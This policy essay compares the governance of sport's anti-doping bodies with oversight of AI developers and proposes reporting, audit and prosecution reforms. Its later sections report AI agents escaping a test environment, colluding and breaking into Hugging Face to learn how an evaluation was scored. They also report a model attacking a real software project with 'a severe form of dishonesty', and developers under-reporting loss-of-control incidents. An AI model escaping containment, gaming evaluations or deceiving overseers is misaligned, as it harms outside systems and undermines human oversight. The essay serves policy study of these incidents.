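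Athletes were paying for the delay. The marathon runner Liliya Shobukhova paid €450,000, ran in the 2012 Olympics, and got €300,000 back when the federation finally banned her. A Paris court found in 2020 that the scheme had brought in more than €3 million. It convicted Diack of corruption and sentenced him to four years in prison, two of them suspended. It also convicted Cissé; Diack's son, a former marketing consultant to the federation; and Gabriel Dollé, who had run the anti-doping department. Diack admitted slowing the cases down but said he did it to protect the federation's finances while it was seeking sponsorship from a Russian state bank.

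Diack's defence is almost as damning as the charge, because even on his own account the president could intervene in ongoing doping cases when a sponsorship was at stake. He could protect an athlete by keeping a case from reaching a hearing, without having to rig the hearing itself. The department that might have objected to his orders reported to him.

### The Athletics Integrity Unit

Sebastian Coe, who had been one of Diack's vice presidents, succeeded him in 2015 and took the files away from the president's office. The Athletics Integrity Unit (AIU) opened in Monaco in April 2017 with a planned budget of $8 million, according to Infobae's *Athletics Integrity Unit begins recruitment* (2021). The unit runs the federation's testing and education, and investigates and prosecutes doping, bribery, match-fixing and, more recently, abuse. A separate disciplinary tribunal hears the cases.

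The unit's board has five independent voting members. One member of the federation's Council and the head of the unit also sit on it, without votes. Under World Athletics' *Athletics Integrity Unit Rules* (2023), the board hires and fires the head without the federation's approval, apart from a background check. The unit's offices must be wholly separate from the federation's. The board must keep case information confidential from World Athletics "in all material respects", so someone in Cissé's position would have no right to see a list of suspects. Board members can lose their seats for serious or persistent breaches of duty, but not for an unwelcome prosecution.

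World Athletics overstates the independence of the Athletics Integrity Unit (AIU) by calling it fully independent. The federation employs the unit's staff, owns its brand, sets its annual budget and must approve any carryover of unspent money. The unit spent $11.9 million in 2024 and raised $3.8 million of that from road races, athletes, shoe companies and others, according to the *AIU Annual Report 2024*. World Athletics covered the remaining two-thirds or so. Board members earned $15,000 that year and the chair $35,000, sums small enough that few of them would compromise themselves to keep the job.

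The appointment process is the weak point. World Athletics' Congress elects the board's five independent members for four years, on the recommendation of a three-person panel. One seat on the panel normally belongs to the unit's chair, currently David Howman, a former director general of WADA. The federation's Council picks the other two, one of whom must be independent of the federation. Members can seek reappointment any number of times. If all five do so at once, the Council's representative on the board replaces the chair on the panel, and the Council would then have chosen the whole panel. All five current terms end in 2027. Congress approved changes to the constitution's provisions on the unit in September 2025, so this description may be out of date.

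The tribunal also depends too much on the unit that prosecutes cases before it. The tribunal's funding can pass through the unit's budget, and the unit's board recommends who should run the tribunal's secretariat. Neither arrangement lets the unit decide a case, but World Athletics could easily pay the tribunal directly.

Even so, the unit has a good record. It handled 100 international-level doping cases in 2024. It issued 56 of that year's 68 first-instance decisions itself, which it can do when an athlete doesn't contest the charge. The tribunal was evidently willing to rule against the people who handled its funding, since the unit has lost some contested cases, including those against Tobi Amusan, the world record holder in the 100 metres hurdles, and the steeplechaser Norah Jeruto.

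In March 2026 World Athletics (2026) announced the end of a nearly decade-long effort to prosecute athletes implicated in Russia's state doping scheme, with 66 successful cases. The unit has also charged officials. In 2019 it accused leaders of the Russian athletics federation of helping to fake documents that excused a high jumper's missed tests, and the federation later admitted the charges. The unit was built to prosecute even a serving president of World Athletics, but no public case has yet required it to do so.

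### Contracting the work out

Weightlifting had a president much like Diack in Tamás Aján of Hungary, who had held senior office in the International Weightlifting Federation since 1976. After a German television documentary accused him of corruption in January 2020, the federation hired Richard McLaren, the Canadian law professor who had investigated Russia's doping scheme. In June, McLaren reported that $10.4 million was unaccounted for, that Aján had collected doping fines from national federations in cash, and that the federation had hidden 40 positive tests. Aján, who had already resigned, denied wrongdoing.

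Weightlifting's federation handed its doping work to the International Testing Agency (ITA) instead of building its own integrity unit, and sent first hearings to CAS. The ITA reviewed the old files and found 146 cases that the federation had mishandled between 2009 and 2019, some of which could no longer be pursued. It then charged Aján, and in 2022 CAS banned him for life.

For a small federation this is probably the better remedy. A federation that cannot spend $12 million a year can share an agency's staff, and a president who wants to suppress a file has to persuade people who don't work for him. A federation can also combine both approaches. World Aquatics has its own integrity unit but uses the agency for testing, which covered 5,345 samples from 1,786 athletes in 2025 (Aquatics Integrity Unit, *2025 Anti-Doping Testing Statistics*, 2026).

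Outsourcing did not change the rest of the federation, however. In October 2020 weightlifting's board ousted Ursula Papandrea, the interim president who had backed the reforms. The federation adopted a new constitution and held fresh elections only when weightlifting risked losing its place at the 2028 Olympics. The agency isn't fully independent of sport either. Its first board, in 2018, had two independent members, including the chair, and one member each from the IOC, the federations and the athletes. A federation that finds the agency too strict can let its contract run out, whereas World Athletics would have to change its constitution to get rid of the AIU.

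### Who tests at the Olympics

The choice between national agencies and hired ones became a public dispute in 2026. WADA's executive committee proposed that at major events an "independent and impartial body", rather than the host country's anti-doping agency, should plan the tests, choose the athletes and manage the results, because the host's agency is more likely to face pressure to protect local athletes (Sport Resolutions, 2026). The host's agency could still help with logistics, education and contacts with the police. This proposal led to the September rule that keeps USADA out of test planning in Los Angeles.

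Sara Carter, the White House drug policy director, replied that federations and the private organisations they hire have even stronger conflicts of interest than national agencies, and noted that the private organisations have not signed the Code. Travis Tygart, USADA's chief executive, called the plan "a dangerous step backwards" in a statement on the agency's website, saying it would hand control back to sport. Both linked the plan to WADA's handling of the 23 Chinese swimmers, which national agencies had criticised. WADA's spokesman said the Americans' real complaint was about dues and the audit Washington wants.

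WADA is right that the host country's agency should be kept away from the test plan. An agency would need unusual courage to catch its own country's star in the opening week of a home Olympics, and excluding it has little downside. The ITA was already in charge of testing at the Paris Games. But Carter is right that moving the job from the host to a body funded by sport replaces political capture with commercial capture. A team from several foreign national agencies would avoid both problems, since none of them would be testing at home or depending on the Olympic movement for work.

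The stakes are also smaller than either side suggests, because most testing happens before athletes arrive at the competition. Before the 2017 world championships, national agencies carried out 2,296 of the 4,146 out-of-competition tests on competing athletes. Before the 2025 championships, they carried out 3,940 of 6,193, or 64%, according to *Howman* (2025), an Athletics Integrity Unit press release that welcomed the increase. WADA's new rule doesn't affect those tests, so USADA will still test American sprinters in the months before the Los Angeles Games.

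AI has a version of the host problem. American officials who test American models may want American companies to beat Chinese ones, and British or Japanese evaluators would have less of that motive. Evaluators from two other countries could write the test plan for a dangerous capability, without giving the developer's home government a veto.

### Terms, files and publication

FIFA's ethics chairs and the AIU's board members both had four-year terms, so fixed terms alone can't explain why the FIFA chairs lost their posts and the AIU board has lasted. A fixed term protects a judge from being dismissed right after a ruling, but it also sets a date when a hostile president can remove the judge without giving a reason.

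| | FIFA's ethics committee in 2017 | Athletics Integrity Unit, 2023 rules | Safety committee of a company's own directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes members | The Council, which the president chairs | A panel of the unit's chair and two people the Council picks | The board |
| Term | Four years, renewable | Four years, renewable without limit | Usually as long as the board wishes |
| Who holds the files | FIFA staff who serve the committee | The unit, which must keep them from the federation | The company |
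| Who publishes | The committee's chairs, within FIFA's secrecy rules | The unit, on its own website | The company |
| Who pays | FIFA | Mostly World Athletics, year by year | The company |

The simplest fix is a single long term with no renewal, staggered so that seats open one at a time. If five members each served ten years and one left every two years, a president with a four-year term could influence only two of the five appointments. Members would also have no reason to please him. The drawback is that a lazy or incompetent member stays for a decade, so the rules need a way to remove someone for neglect, with an outsider deciding whether the neglect is real.

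Control of the case files probably matters more than the length of terms. Diack did not have to dismiss anyone, because his lawyer had access to the cases. FIFA's removal of the two chairs did so much damage partly because they took their knowledge of several hundred cases with them. If the AIU lost its whole board, the head and staff would still have the evidence, and the federation would have no right to it.

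Garcia's experience shows why the investigator needs a right to publish without the judge's approval. He had both the evidence and his job, but Eckert's summary still stood as the official version for two and a half years. An investigator could be allowed to publish a redacted report after a fixed period, say 90 days. Anyone who wanted to withhold a particular passage would have to persuade an outside judge that it would endanger a witness.

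### Safety committees inside AI companies

AI developers also have committees that are supposed to restrain their leaders. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can halt the release of a model. This gives it more power than FIFA's committee had, because it can act before any harm is done.

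But the members are directors, and directors who confront a chief executive can lose their seats. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board, whereas Eckert and Borbély completed their terms.

Anthropic tried a different design. As the company described it in 2023, a trust whose members hold no shares in Anthropic would eventually elect a majority of the board, and the trustees would choose their own successors. Neither the chief executive nor the investors could decline to renew a trustee, a protection the FIFA chairs lacked. The weakness was that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as FIFA's Congress could and did in 2016 with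 its own committees.

A developer that wanted a committee its leaders couldn't easily get rid of could borrow most of the AIU's rules. The committee would hire its own small staff, who would report to nobody else in the company. It would have a right to see test results and incident logs, and an outside law firm or a state agency would hold a copy of its files, so the evidence would survive if the members were dismissed. It would also publish its own decisions. OpenAI's dispute with California shows why the right to publish matters. The state's attorney general alleges that the company did not disclose most of its loss-of-control incidents, and a committee with that right could have made the total public without a subpoena.

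California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to send monthly updates on the investigation to any employee who uses it. FairSquare, by contrast, waited nine months for a second message from FIFA. SB 53 does not require updates to outsiders, so an organization such as the Midas Project could not use it to find out what a company had done about its complaint.

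Internal committees will remain weaker than integrity units, because a corporate board can usually dissolve its own committees, and shareholders can replace the board. An agreement with a state attorney general makes it harder to dissolve a committee, because the attorney general can sue if the company breaks the agreement. It seems wise to use such a committee as an early investigator, because it sees the evidence first, but not to rely on it as the final judge.

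### Frazier's case against a single AI body

*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that it would be a mistake to put every job in one expert organisation outside the companies. The proposed "FINRA for AI" might write the standards, accredit auditors, inspect laboratories, investigate failures, settle disputes, certify models and suspend releases, and with all those powers it could decide which companies survive.

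Frazier's argument depends on the history of securities regulation. A 1934 law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC in reserve. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's power to a shotgun kept behind the door. The exchanges' failures led Congress to expand the SEC's control in 1975, and FINRA now works under close federal supervision. Frazier expects that the more an AI body can punish, the more supervision the Constitution and Congress will require, until it is as slow as the agency it was meant to replace.

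He would divide the work by how coercive it is. Competing private bodies would do research, write technical standards, test models and audit companies. A hybrid body might issue provisional certificates or recommend repairs. Either only a federal agency could force a company to disclose information, fine it or block a release, or such orders would take effect only after a prompt independent review. He would set up several small FINRAs, each under the agency that knows its field, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for hacking and the Department of Health and Human Services for biology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would set the minimum standard and decide which models count as frontier.

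Experience in sport supports Frazier's separation of adjudication from investigation, which has served athletes well. But the Athletics Integrity Unit (AIU) does its own testing, investigation and prosecution, and its results are among the best in sport, so there is no obvious need to separate those three jobs. Investigators who already understand the tests work faster. Frazier may be dividing some functions that belong together, which would slow cases as they pass between bodies that each have only part of the information.

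Frazier's plan is also less protected from politics than it looks. FIFA had separate investigators and judges, but this did not protect them in 2017, because the same Council chose both. Each of his small FINRA-style bodies would answer to an agency whose head the president can fire at will. A president who wanted to spare one developer would have to pressure several officials instead of one, but he would have appointed all of them. Dividing the work would give much more protection if different outsiders appointed the people who run the bodies, for example state governments for one and a panel of retired judges for another.

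Frazier concedes that developers might shop for the most lenient body, and relies on the common minimum standard to limit this. His proposal deals less well with cases that fall under more than one body. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test and broke into Hugging Face, the break-in was a cybersecurity matter, but the escape was a loss of control, and no existing agency specialises in that. Each body could reasonably leave the case to another. Congress would have to name one agency in advance to take charge of the whole incident, with access to the others' evidence, or a case like Hugging Face could stall for months while the agencies decided which of them was responsible.

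## Who decides to open a case

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) has never ruled on the 23 Chinese swimmers who tested positive for a heart drug in 2021. Nobody who could have taken the case there went through with it, so the independence of the arbitrators made no difference. Before a tribunal can hear a case, somebody has to find evidence, and an organisation with the right to bring a charge or an appeal has to be willing to do so. A case can stop at either point without outsiders noticing.

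### How much doping the tests miss

Laboratories found signs of banned substances or methods in 0.80% of the 288,865 samples they analysed in 2023, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. Some of those athletes had medical permission to take the drug, so the share of violations was a little lower.

Athletes admit to far more doping when they can do so safely. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2011 survey of 2,167 athletes at the world athletics championships in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. Each athlete thought of a person whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether it fell in the first half of the year. Otherwise the athlete answered whether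 they had knowingly used a banned substance or method in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a "yes" or "no" and didn't know which question it answered, so nobody could tell who had confessed.

The method works only for groups. Out of 300 athletes, about 100 will get the harmless question, and about 50 of those will say yes. If 137 athletes say yes in total, about 87 of them must be among the 200 or so who got the doping question, which is about 43.5% of that group. The actual estimates were 43.6% for Daegu, with a margin of about four points either way, and 57.1% for Doha.

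Athletes at both events also took a second survey. They read four statements about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. The results, published in *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022), were much lower than those of the first survey. Andrea Petróczi had also worked on the first study.

| | Doping, Daegu | Doping, Doha | Supplement use, Doha |
|---|---|---|---|
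| Positive drug tests | 0.5% | 3.6% | not tested |
| First survey | 43.6% | 57.1% | 70.1% |
| Second survey, as Petróczi and colleagues analysed it | 21.2% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| Second survey, as Ulrich's group reanalysed it | at least 36.7% | at least 39.9% | at least 55.3% |

The supplement question checked the method, since vitamins are legal and other research finds that about 70% of elite athletes take supplements. The method passed this check in the first survey but failed it badly in the second. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* that athletes lost count because they had to keep the total in their heads, and their reanalysis allows for that.

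Petróczi's group also has a reasonable argument. It estimated that almost a third of the Daegu athletes had not followed the second survey's instructions, and warned that athletes may misunderstand or ignore the instructions in any survey of this type. Most other such surveys have produced estimates of doping among elite athletes between 0 and 25%. Both groups are defending methods they helped to develop. Neither can say much about doping today, as Ulrich's group admits.

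The first survey looks more reliable, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Even the low end of Petróczi's range for Daegu, 9.7%, is about 19 times the share of positive tests. The comparison is rough because a drug test covers a short period and the survey covered a year. Still, testing alone will not bring most dopers before a tribunal. Agencies also need informants, laboratory records and help from the police.

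Even the survey's publication was delayed. Its results were under embargo, and the athletics federation approved publication only in late 2016, after *The New York Times* had printed the main figures and a British parliamentary committee had put the manuscript online. The journal published the study in August 2017, six years after the championships.

### Russia's informants

Vitaly Stepanov worked for Russia's national anti-doping agency and came to believe that it was helping athletes to dope. He first told WADA officials about this in 2010 and kept writing to them for years. His wife, Yuliya Stepanova, ran the 800 metres for Russia and had also doped. After her ban in 2013, she secretly recorded coaches, officials and other athletes talking about drugs.

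WADA could appeal against other bodies' decisions, but it had no express power to run its own investigations until a new edition of the Code took effect in January 2015. It usually passed tips to the national agency or the federation. But Stepanov was accusing the national agency itself, and the federation was run by Lamine Diack, whose lawyer was already delaying the Russian files. Jack Robertson, WADA's chief investigator, put the Stepanovs in touch with Hajo Seppelt, a journalist for the German broadcaster ARD. Seppelt's film aired in December 2014, after the Stepanovs had left Russia.

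Later that month WADA set up a commission under Dick Pound, its first president. In November 2015 the commission reported systematic doping in Russian athletics and found that the head of the Moscow laboratory, Grigory Rodchenkov, had destroyed more than 1,400 samples before WADA's inspectors arrived. WADA then suspended the laboratory. It had always had that power, so it was not quite as helpless before 2015 as its lack of investigators suggests.

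The commission could investigate only athletics. Rodchenkov moved to the United States, and in May 2016 he told *The New York Times* how Russia had cheated at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Within days WADA appointed Richard McLaren, who had served on Pound's commission, to investigate. McLaren confirmed the story in July. *The Anti-Doping Dilemma* (Patel, Haberlin-Chambers and Brecker) describes how security agents swapped urine samples through a hole in the laboratory wall. In December McLaren reported that more than 1,000 athletes had taken part in or benefited from the scheme.

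McLaren could not force anyone to testify, and his task was to expose the system rather than to prove a case against each athlete. Proving individual cases became possible only after WADA obtained the Moscow laboratory's data in 2019. WADA closed the operation in April 2026, 16 years after Stepanov first approached the agency. By then the operation had led to 302 sanctions against 291 athletes in 22 sports, according to Patel and colleagues.

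Both inquiries began soon after a news report. Stepanov's private warnings, which started more than four years before the film, had not been enough to start one. WADA later told a US House hearing that it had needed an investigations team to uncover the scheme sooner. It got that team and a 65% budget increase, as Travis Tygart, the head of USADA, complained to senators in 2025 (*Testimony of Travis T. Tygart*). So WADA had both the power and the staff to investigate when the Chinese positives arrived in 2021.

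### The positives in Shijiazhuang

In early January 2021, swimmers from across China raced without spectators in Shijiazhuang. Because of COVID-19, all but the local club's swimmers stayed in one hotel, which was closed to the public. CHINADA, China's national anti-doping agency, took 60 urine samples from 39 swimmers. The laboratory found tiny amounts of trimetazidine, a heart drug, in 28 of the samples, from 23 swimmers. The concentrations were between 0.1 and 1.7 nanograms per millilitre. WADA banned the drug in 2014, and by 2021 the ban applied both in and out of competition, with any amount counting as a positive.

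After a positive test like this, an agency normally notifies the athlete and imposes a provisional suspension, as USADA did with Erriyon Knighton. CHINADA did neither. It decided early that the cases were abnormal and asked the public authorities to investigate the hotel. More than two months after the competition, investigators took 910 samples and found traces of the drug on carts that held seasoning containers, in a kitchen drain and ventilation hood. They found none in food or inside the containers, and they never identified anyone on the hotel staff who took the drug. On 15 June CHINADA concluded that the swimmers had eaten contaminated food and had broken no rule.

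WADA had until 4 August to appeal. *Investigation Report* (Cottier, 2024) uses emails to reconstruct what happened inside WADA. CHINADA had written to WADA in March and April and sent a draft decision for comment on 31 May, but WADA did not comment. Its staff worked hard on the case after the final decision. Olivier Rabin, WADA's science director, got data from the drug's developer and estimated that the swimmers would have had to swallow "a few micrograms", which he thought was a lot for contamination. His colleague Irene Mazzoni found the Chinese explanation difficult to believe. Neither could disprove it, and outside lawyers had advised that an appeal would probably fail. The swimming federation filed a precautionary appeal on 14 July and withdrew it a week later.

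On 31 July WADA's legal director told colleagues by email that the case was closed. WADA didn't inform CHINADA, the swimming federation or the swimmers. The Tokyo Olympics had already begun. Tygart counts 13 of the 23 swimmers in China's team there, and Dawn's *Final report clears WADA over China swimmers* says 11 competed in Paris three years later.

Informants told WADA's investigators in 2022 and 2023 that Chinese swimmers had escaped prosecution. The investigators checked whether WADA had dealt with the cases, replied that it had, and asked for further evidence, but received none. On 20 April 2024 *The New York Times* and ARD made the cases public. Three days later WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, contacted Eric Cottier, a former chief prosecutor of the Swiss canton of Vaud, about a review.

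### Critics and WADA

WADA asked Cottier whether it had shown bias towards China or given way to improper influence, and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable. He found no sign of bias or interference and considered the decision reasonable. He also called WADA's silence about CHINADA's breaches "curious". Three departments had received the April letter, and he suspected that each had assumed another would act if necessary. He thought it fair to say that WADA had no file, only chains of emails.

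Critics, most prominently Tygart, argue that even if the swimmers were innocent, the Code required CHINADA to find a violation without fault, cancel their results from that competition and publish the decision. Clean Chinese swimmers would then have moved up in the rankings. Critics also doubt the contamination story, because trimetazidine is a prescription drug that farmers do not give to livestock, and nobody found the source. The previous year, WADA had closed an inquiry into claims of systematic doping by a Chinese defector, who had told its investigators that China gave athletes this drug. Yet WADA's investigations department played no part in the swimmers' case. Tygart adds that China has paid WADA $1.8 million beyond its dues since 2018, though he concedes that no evidence of a deal has surfaced.

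USADA CEO Travis Tygart objects to the Cottier review itself because WADA chose the reviewer and wrote both questions. In *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA's Full Cottier Report*, he calls for a new investigation in which neutral outsiders choose the investigator and the scope.

WADA's reasons for not appealing are also serious. An appeal could at most have changed a finding of no violation to one of no fault, and WADA says it has never appealed for such a change. The swimmers would still have gone to Tokyo, because CAS wouldn't have ruled in time. WADA also hadn't challenged several earlier cases of group contamination, including that of 109 young footballers at a 2011 tournament in Mexico, whose positive tests the authorities blamed on meat. The drug's developer put the smallest active dose at 7.5 milligrams, thousands of times more than Rabin's estimate of what the swimmers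 had swallowed. WADA also argues that CHINADA's inquiry spared each swimmer from having to investigate a hotel kitchen during a pandemic.

The scientific evidence supports WADA less than WADA has claimed. According to Tygart, WADA told CBS News that the evidence pointed only to contamination. Xavier Declèves, the pharmacologist whom Cottier consulted, ruled out an effective dose during the competition. But he said the drug levels alone did not favour contamination over deliberate use that had ended about 5 to 11 days earlier.

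The circumstances are more persuasive. The swimmers came from seven clubs, and most had tested negative in the weeks before and after. The one who tested positive on all three days had tested negative on 22 December. If that swimmer was doping, they must have started a course of the drug just after the December test and stopped within days, which Cottier thought barely possible. The range of clubs is weaker evidence, since a national doping programme would also cover many clubs, as Russia's did. But it would be odd for such a programme to leave the same faint trace in 23 people at once, and contamination is probably the explanation.

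Whether WADA should have appealed is still an open question. Cottier reasoned that to challenge an explanation, an appellant needs another that is at least as plausible. But the Code puts the burden on the athlete, who has to show that an innocent explanation is more likely than not. Knighton named the bakery and the dish he blamed for his positive test, and WADA still took him to CAS, which banned him for four years. CAS also banned the Russian skater Kamila Valieva for four years over trimetazidine after WADA and others appealed. Knighton and Valieva each tested positive alone, whereas the swimmers could have made a good argument to a tribunal that 23 people testing positive in one hotel is evidence of a shared source.

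Cottier also thought it disproportionate to put 23 swimmers through an appeal when they had never had a hearing. CHINADA had skipped the hearing, so by this logic an agency could protect its athletes from appeals by breaking the procedure. An appeal would have meant some busy weeks for WADA before the Olympics, but without one the swimmers have no ruling that clears them, and suspicion has followed them since 2024. At the time of Cottier's review, the samples were still in Beijing. He considered sending them abroad for a second analysis but decided against it because nobody had alleged tampering.

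### Jannik Sinner's three months

WADA used its discretion much more openly in the case of Jannik Sinner, then the world's top-ranked tennis player. He tested positive twice in March 2024 for clostebol, an anabolic steroid. Sinner said his physiotherapist had used a spray containing the drug on a cut finger and then massaged him. An independent tribunal accepted this in August and found no fault. WADA appealed to CAS and asked for a ban of one to two years.

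In February 2025, two months before the hearing, WADA and Sinner settled the case by agreeing to a three-month ban. WADA said publicly that it accepted his explanation and that he had not meant to cheat, but that athletes are responsible for their staff's mistakes. The ban ended in early May, so he missed no Grand Slam tournament. Several players were furious, and the players' association that Novak Djokovic co-founded said that case-by-case discretion was a cover for "tailored deals".

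The settlement was lenient, but it may have been right, since a year's ban is harsh for a violation caused by somebody else's bandage. People could debate it because they knew the facts, the sanction and WADA's reasons. Most such deals are less visible. The Code has let WADA and an agency agree a sanction with an athlete since 2021, and Tygart told senators that WADA had used the provision at least 67 times. He said only 13 of those agreements apparently appeared in detail in the papers for WADA's board and executive committee. The Code also sets no test for when WADA should settle, so athletes without a prominent lawyer have to guess what settlement they could get.

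### Opening cases and refusing them

Three organisations could have acted against the Chinese swimmers. But CHINADA had cleared them, and the swimming federation's executive director told Cottier that it has never appealed against a national agency's decision unless WADA did too. WADA in turn was reassured by the federation's scientific adviser, who favoured contamination as the explanation. So the right to appeal was less widely shared than it seemed. Giving several bodies this right helps only if they decide separately, and it would help more if one of them had a stake in the outcome. A swimmer who finished just behind one of the 23 in Tokyo had the strongest motive to appeal but no right to do so. Losing athletes might file many bad-tempered appeals, but an outside reviewer could refuse permission for the weak ones.

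Rivals can't appeal against a decision they have never heard of, so publishing decisions is as important as allowing appeals. The Code generally stops an agency from publishing a ruling that clears an athlete unless the athlete agrees. This protects innocent people, but an agency could publish its reasons without naming anyone. In 2021, a notice that 23 swimmers at one hotel had tested positive and that no source had been found would have been enough for other scientists to ask questions while the evidence was fresh.

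WADA has moved some way towards this. A working group of its executive committee, which included Rahul Gupta, the American drug policy director, proposed reforms in December 2024, and the committee approved them unanimously. WADA's *Working Group on the Cottier Report Implementation* (2024) recommends that an agency wanting to drop a positive test without the normal procedure first refer it to an Independent Review Expert. Agencies would have 21 days to tell an athlete about a positive test and then ten days to impose a mandatory suspension. If an agency missed the suspension deadline, others could treat the failure to suspend as a decision and appeal it. WADA would add an alarm to its database for cases left pending too long and would send high-risk cases to its investigators. The group passed the rule changes to the drafters of the 2027 Code.

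The expert would review the national agency's choice but not WADA's later choice about whether to appeal, which was the other decision in the swimmers' case. A reviewer picked after a scandal by the body under review, as WADA picked Cottier, will always face doubts, however honest he is. Cottier did a good deal to answer them. WADA's general counsel, Ross Wenzel, who had advised on the case in 2021 as an outside lawyer, had sorted the emails for him. So Cottier had forensic experts from the University of Lausanne search WADA's systems with their own keywords, and they found only minor gaps. But he did not formally interview the staff who had made the decision. A standing reviewer, appointed by outsiders for a fixed term and free to choose the questions, would start with more trust.

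Informants need a way to report that bypasses the people they accuse. Stepanov's only official routes led back to his own employer or to Diack's federation. Informants also need to be able to continue their careers and live safely after they report. In 2016 the IOC refused to let Stepanova run at the Rio Olympics as a neutral athlete, citing her own past doping. That August somebody broke into her account in WADA's database, where athletes enter their addresses so that testers can find them, and the family moved house. Athletes thinking of coming forward that summer would have seen that they might lose their careers and have to leave their homes.

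### When the only witness is the developer

In sport, the athlete and a doctor may be the only people who know about doping. AI incidents usually leave detailed logs, but the developer owns them. If California's attorney general is right that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 loss-of-control incidents, the company had already detected the rest, so a duty to report would have closed the gap but better tests would not have.

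California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Members of the public can file reports too. But the definition of a critical safety incident largely depends on actual harm, so the Hugging Face hack fell outside it. This is like requiring a positive drug test to be reported only if the athlete won a medal. An escape that harms nobody is the best kind to learn from, so the duty to report should begin when an agent leaves its test environment or acts against an outside system without permission.

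A wide reporting duty would produce many reports. Suppose five developers each filed 80 a year. If each report took one person two days, the 400 reports would take 800 working days, the work of about four full-time staff. If 5% deserved a full inquiry, there would be 20 inquiries a year. That workload would be affordable, and the staff could publish a line or two on why they closed each of the other 380.

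Three inquiries in 2026 show what the AI field has managed without such a system. In August METR, an independent evaluation group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It found that agents meant to work in isolation had communicated and cooperated on a large scale, and that their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. The investigation is the closest AI equivalent to Pound's commission, and it was much faster, appearing within weeks of the incident. But like McLaren, METR could not compel anyone to hand over evidence, and it had no tribunal to send its findings to.

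In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. A claim of low risk works much like a decision not to open a case. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Cottier had reached much the same verdict on WADA, finding its decision defensible but its process poor. METR also saw examples left out of the public version, which led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. METR had confidential access and could publish an unwelcome opinion, which is very close to what the swimmers' case lacked in 2021, but a developer can decline the next review.

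The UK AI Security Institute had to investigate an incident in one of its own tests. In July, an Anthropic model it was testing attacked a real software project. The institute says that no harm resulted. It replayed the scenario to find out why the model had behaved as it did, and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic published its own assessment, in which it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both accounts were frank, but the institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. That also raises a question about the institute's judgement, which neither it nor Anthropic is well placed to answer. Another country's institute could have led that part of the investigation.

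*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors with deep access to companies' private information, and for reviews that start automatically after a serious incident or a major release. The automatic triggers are the most useful part for opening cases, because nobody needs the courage to start one. According to the paper, developers now grant access through one-off contracts and can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. WADA controlled the same three things when it hired Cottier. Under the proposal, a company could correct factual errors before publication but not shape the conclusions, and public versions could be redacted. The proposal would help less when an auditor finds a violation and no authority wants to act on it.

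In California that authority is the attorney general. He is in the position WADA was in with the swimmers, except that no one else can bring a case. The state could keep him as the main prosecutor but require him to answer a documented complaint, such as the Midas Project's against OpenAI, within 90 days and to publish his reasons if he declines to prosecute. An independent reviewer could then let the complainant, or a company harmed by an incident, take the case to a tribunal. The reviewer would probably uphold most refusals, because prosecutors have limited staff and some complaints come from rivals or from people who oppose AI altogether.

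AI whistleblowers are better off than the Stepanovs in some ways, since they rarely have to leave the country. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, and lets them go directly to the attorney general. It doesn't cover contractors and outside evaluators, who may be the first to see an agent misbehave. Employees can also face financial pressure. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms after reporters exposed them. A law could void any contract that stops a person from reporting an incident to the authorities, and extend the same protection to the staff of evaluation groups, whose employers could lose access to a developer's models if staff spoke up.

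## Proof and speed

Once someone opens a case, the tribunal has to decide whether the accusation is true in time for the answer to matter. Doping tribunals have an advantage because their main evidence is a chemical test. Their rules of proof also favour the accuser at almost every step.

### How an agency proves doping

The next edition of the anti-doping rules, the World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Liability is strict, as in the Knighton case, and for most substances any amount in the sample is enough to prove a violation. The result from the A bottle is sufficient unless the B bottle is also tested, in which case the two results must match.

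The Code presumes that accredited laboratories followed the official standard. To rebut this, an athlete must show that the laboratory probably departed from the standard in a way that could reasonably have caused the positive result. If the athlete shows this, the agency must prove that the departure did not cause the result. An athlete who disputes the scientific method itself must first notify WADA, which may then join the case as a party.

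The agency must prove the violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the panel. This standard is higher than the balance of probability (more likely than not) and lower than the criminal standard of beyond reasonable doubt. The Code compares it to the standard most countries use for professional misconduct, and gives no percentage. A laboratory result normally meets it easily, so the standard matters most when there is no positive test and the agency relies on witnesses, messages or blood records.

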